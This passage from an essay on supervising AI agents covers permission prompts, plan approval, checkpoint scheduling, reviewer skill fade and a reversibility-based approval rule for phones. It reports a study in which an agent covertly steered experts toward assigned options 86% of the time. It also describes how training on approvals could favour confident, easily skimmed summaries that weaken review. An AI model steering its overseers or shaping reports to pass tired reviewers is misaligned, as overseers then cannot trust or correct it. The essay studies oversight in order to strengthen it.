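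- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so people met it constantly, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.
- Yan's participants read plain descriptions with the amount or recipient, and had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands while working on something else.

### Approving plans instead of steps

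Busy agents produce more than people have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People in that position might do better to make a few large decisions carefully than to rush through hundreds of small ones.

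Claude Code users seem to engage more with large decisions. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan is written in ordinary language, and users usually have an opinion about it because it concerns what they want. It also arrives early, often while they are still at the desk where they assigned the task.

But many of these refusals may have nothing to do with danger, and a plan can't show mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. The programmer could read "repair the login page, test it, push the branch" carefully and find nothing wrong, because the agent wrote the password into a file later.

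Experts can also be easy to steer on large questions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The task included four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. For each choice, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

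The result shows that approving a plan can mean adopting the agent's preferences without noticing. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked for reasons, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the result doesn't show that experts would accept a bad plan as readily. A phone card with one recommended plan and an Approve button leaves little room for alternatives, but showing the option that the agent rejected would take one more line.

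### Choosing when the agent stops

A person can also check the work partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Most looked at the result, searched the record from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. In simplified form, the expected cost of one check is

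time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

Checking after every step limits the work a mistake can spoil, but the user must spend time confirming each step. A single check at the end requires only one confirmation, but an early mistake can spoil all the later work. Even if each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step task has only a 35% chance of being right throughout. The researchers' program weighs confirmation time against the time lost to mistakes and chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

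Forty-eight people tested the schedule by supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

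The simulated agent made mistakes in 7% to 12.5% of its steps, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The model also assumes that a user who looks at the work can tell whether it is right, which may not hold on a phone. The program treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct, so if the user approves work that contains an error, the program stops looking for it. A better schedule for someone about to leave their desk would put a check just before they go, when they can still see the full record and an early mistake is still easy to fix.

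Users seem to move away from step-by-step approval on their own as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

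Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that doesn't pause for permission. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like refusals, interruptions are mostly a way of steering the agent, and the data don't show how many stopped something harmful.

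This way of supervising also depends on having the work in view. A programmer who has the agent's window open can notice it working in the wrong folder, but one with only a watch sees nothing until the agent sends a notification. Someone away from their desk therefore has to rely more on the agent to stop on its own. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval. A choice between two approaches may fit quite well on a phone if the user understands the difference.

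### Keeping the reviewer able to judge

All these arrangements reduce how often people review an agent's actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the skills they need to do it well.

Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators' fading skills to people who supervise agents. These supervisors may also become more willing to accept whatever looks fluent. Companies may make this worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour agents that write them, and the next reviewer will have even less reason to look closely.

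Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers could have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. Employers could rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also have someone who doesn't benefit from an action approve it, so that the programmer who wants the login page fixed by evening isn't the only person to approve the push.

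Several of these measures work even when the reviewer's judgement is already poor. The paper acknowledges that others carry risks. An employer could look for reviews that are as short for complicated actions as for simple ones, but this is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it could wait a few seconds before tapping Allow.

The evidence for the central claim is still indirect. It comes largely from older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and studies of people using chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with an AI. None of it measures whether people who have approved an agent's actions for a year catch fewer bad ones than when they started. Critics might also expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results of a search, but authorising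 an agent's actions requires them to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds.

Even if they are right about lost skills, that doesn't mean people should keep approving routine requests for practice. A programmer learns very little about code by tapping Allow fifty times a day. Automated checks could handle those requests, and the employer could set aside some of the saved time for writing and reviewing code at a desk. The danger is that the employer sets aside no time for this, and the few difficult requests that remain go to someone who no longer knows the system.

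### A rule based on reversibility and evidence

When a request arrives on a phone, the user can answer it there or wait until they reach a computer. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than

chance of harm × (detection rate on the desktop − detection rate on the phone) × loss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an action has a 1% chance of being harmful and the harm would take 20 hours to repair. The user would detect it 20% of the time on a phone and 70% of the time on a desktop. Waiting to review the action on a desktop would then save an average of 1% × 50% × 20 hours, or six minutes, of repair time.

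The six-minute limit applies to how much useful work the user loses through the delay, not to how long the agent waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the company's report doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. If the agent has other things to do, and the user therefore loses only three minutes of useful work for each hour of waiting, the user should be willing to wait two hours.

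| Situation | What waiting is worth |
|---|---|
| The original example | 6 minutes |
| The user can undo the harm in 10 minutes | 3 seconds |
| The card shows the deciding evidence, so detection on the phone rises to 65% | 36 seconds |
| The action has a 5% chance of being harmful | 30 minutes |

Being able to undo an action reduces the loss from a mistaken approval, and fitting the deciding evidence on the card narrows the gap between the detection rates on small and large screens. Either one removes most of the reason to wait for a larger screen, which suggests sending a request to the small screen when at least one of them holds.

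| | The deciding evidence fits on the small screen | It doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The user can easily undo the action | Let an automated check decide, and ask only if the user's intention is unclear | Let an automated check decide, and review the results later at a desk |
| The user can't easily undo it | Ask on the phone | Hold the action until the user reaches a larger screen |

A phone is suitable for reviewing a refund request for a television, since the user can see the shop, the amount and the reason. It is also suitable for reviewing a short email to a colleague. A change to live infrastructure usually has to wait until the user is at a desk. A standing rule should block any action the user would never want before it becomes a request.

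The program that carries out the actions should determine which ones are reversible, because an agent that has misunderstood an action may also be wrong about whether the user can undo it. The program also has to allow for how long people take to notice a mistake. A deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is recoverable only if someone notices it is gone within that time. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, for example by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

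Holding irreversible actions might not create a long queue. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible. However, a model classified each action separately, often without information about what the customer's software did next. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to something irreversible, as in the invoice example.

The rule restricts only approval. The user should be able to refuse an action or stop the agent from any screen, because a mistaken refusal usually wastes minutes, while a mistaken approval may waste days.

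For the branch with the login repair, the destination is public and the changed lines don't fit on the card, so the phone should offer every reply except "Push". If the programmer has already read this exact version at a desk, the card can include "Push" too, because the phone only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Approving from the phone without having read the lines can also be the better choice if the shop's login page is down and no customer can place an order, because an hour's delay may do far more harm than skipping the check. Even then, the programmer could first ask a colleague at a desk to read the diff.
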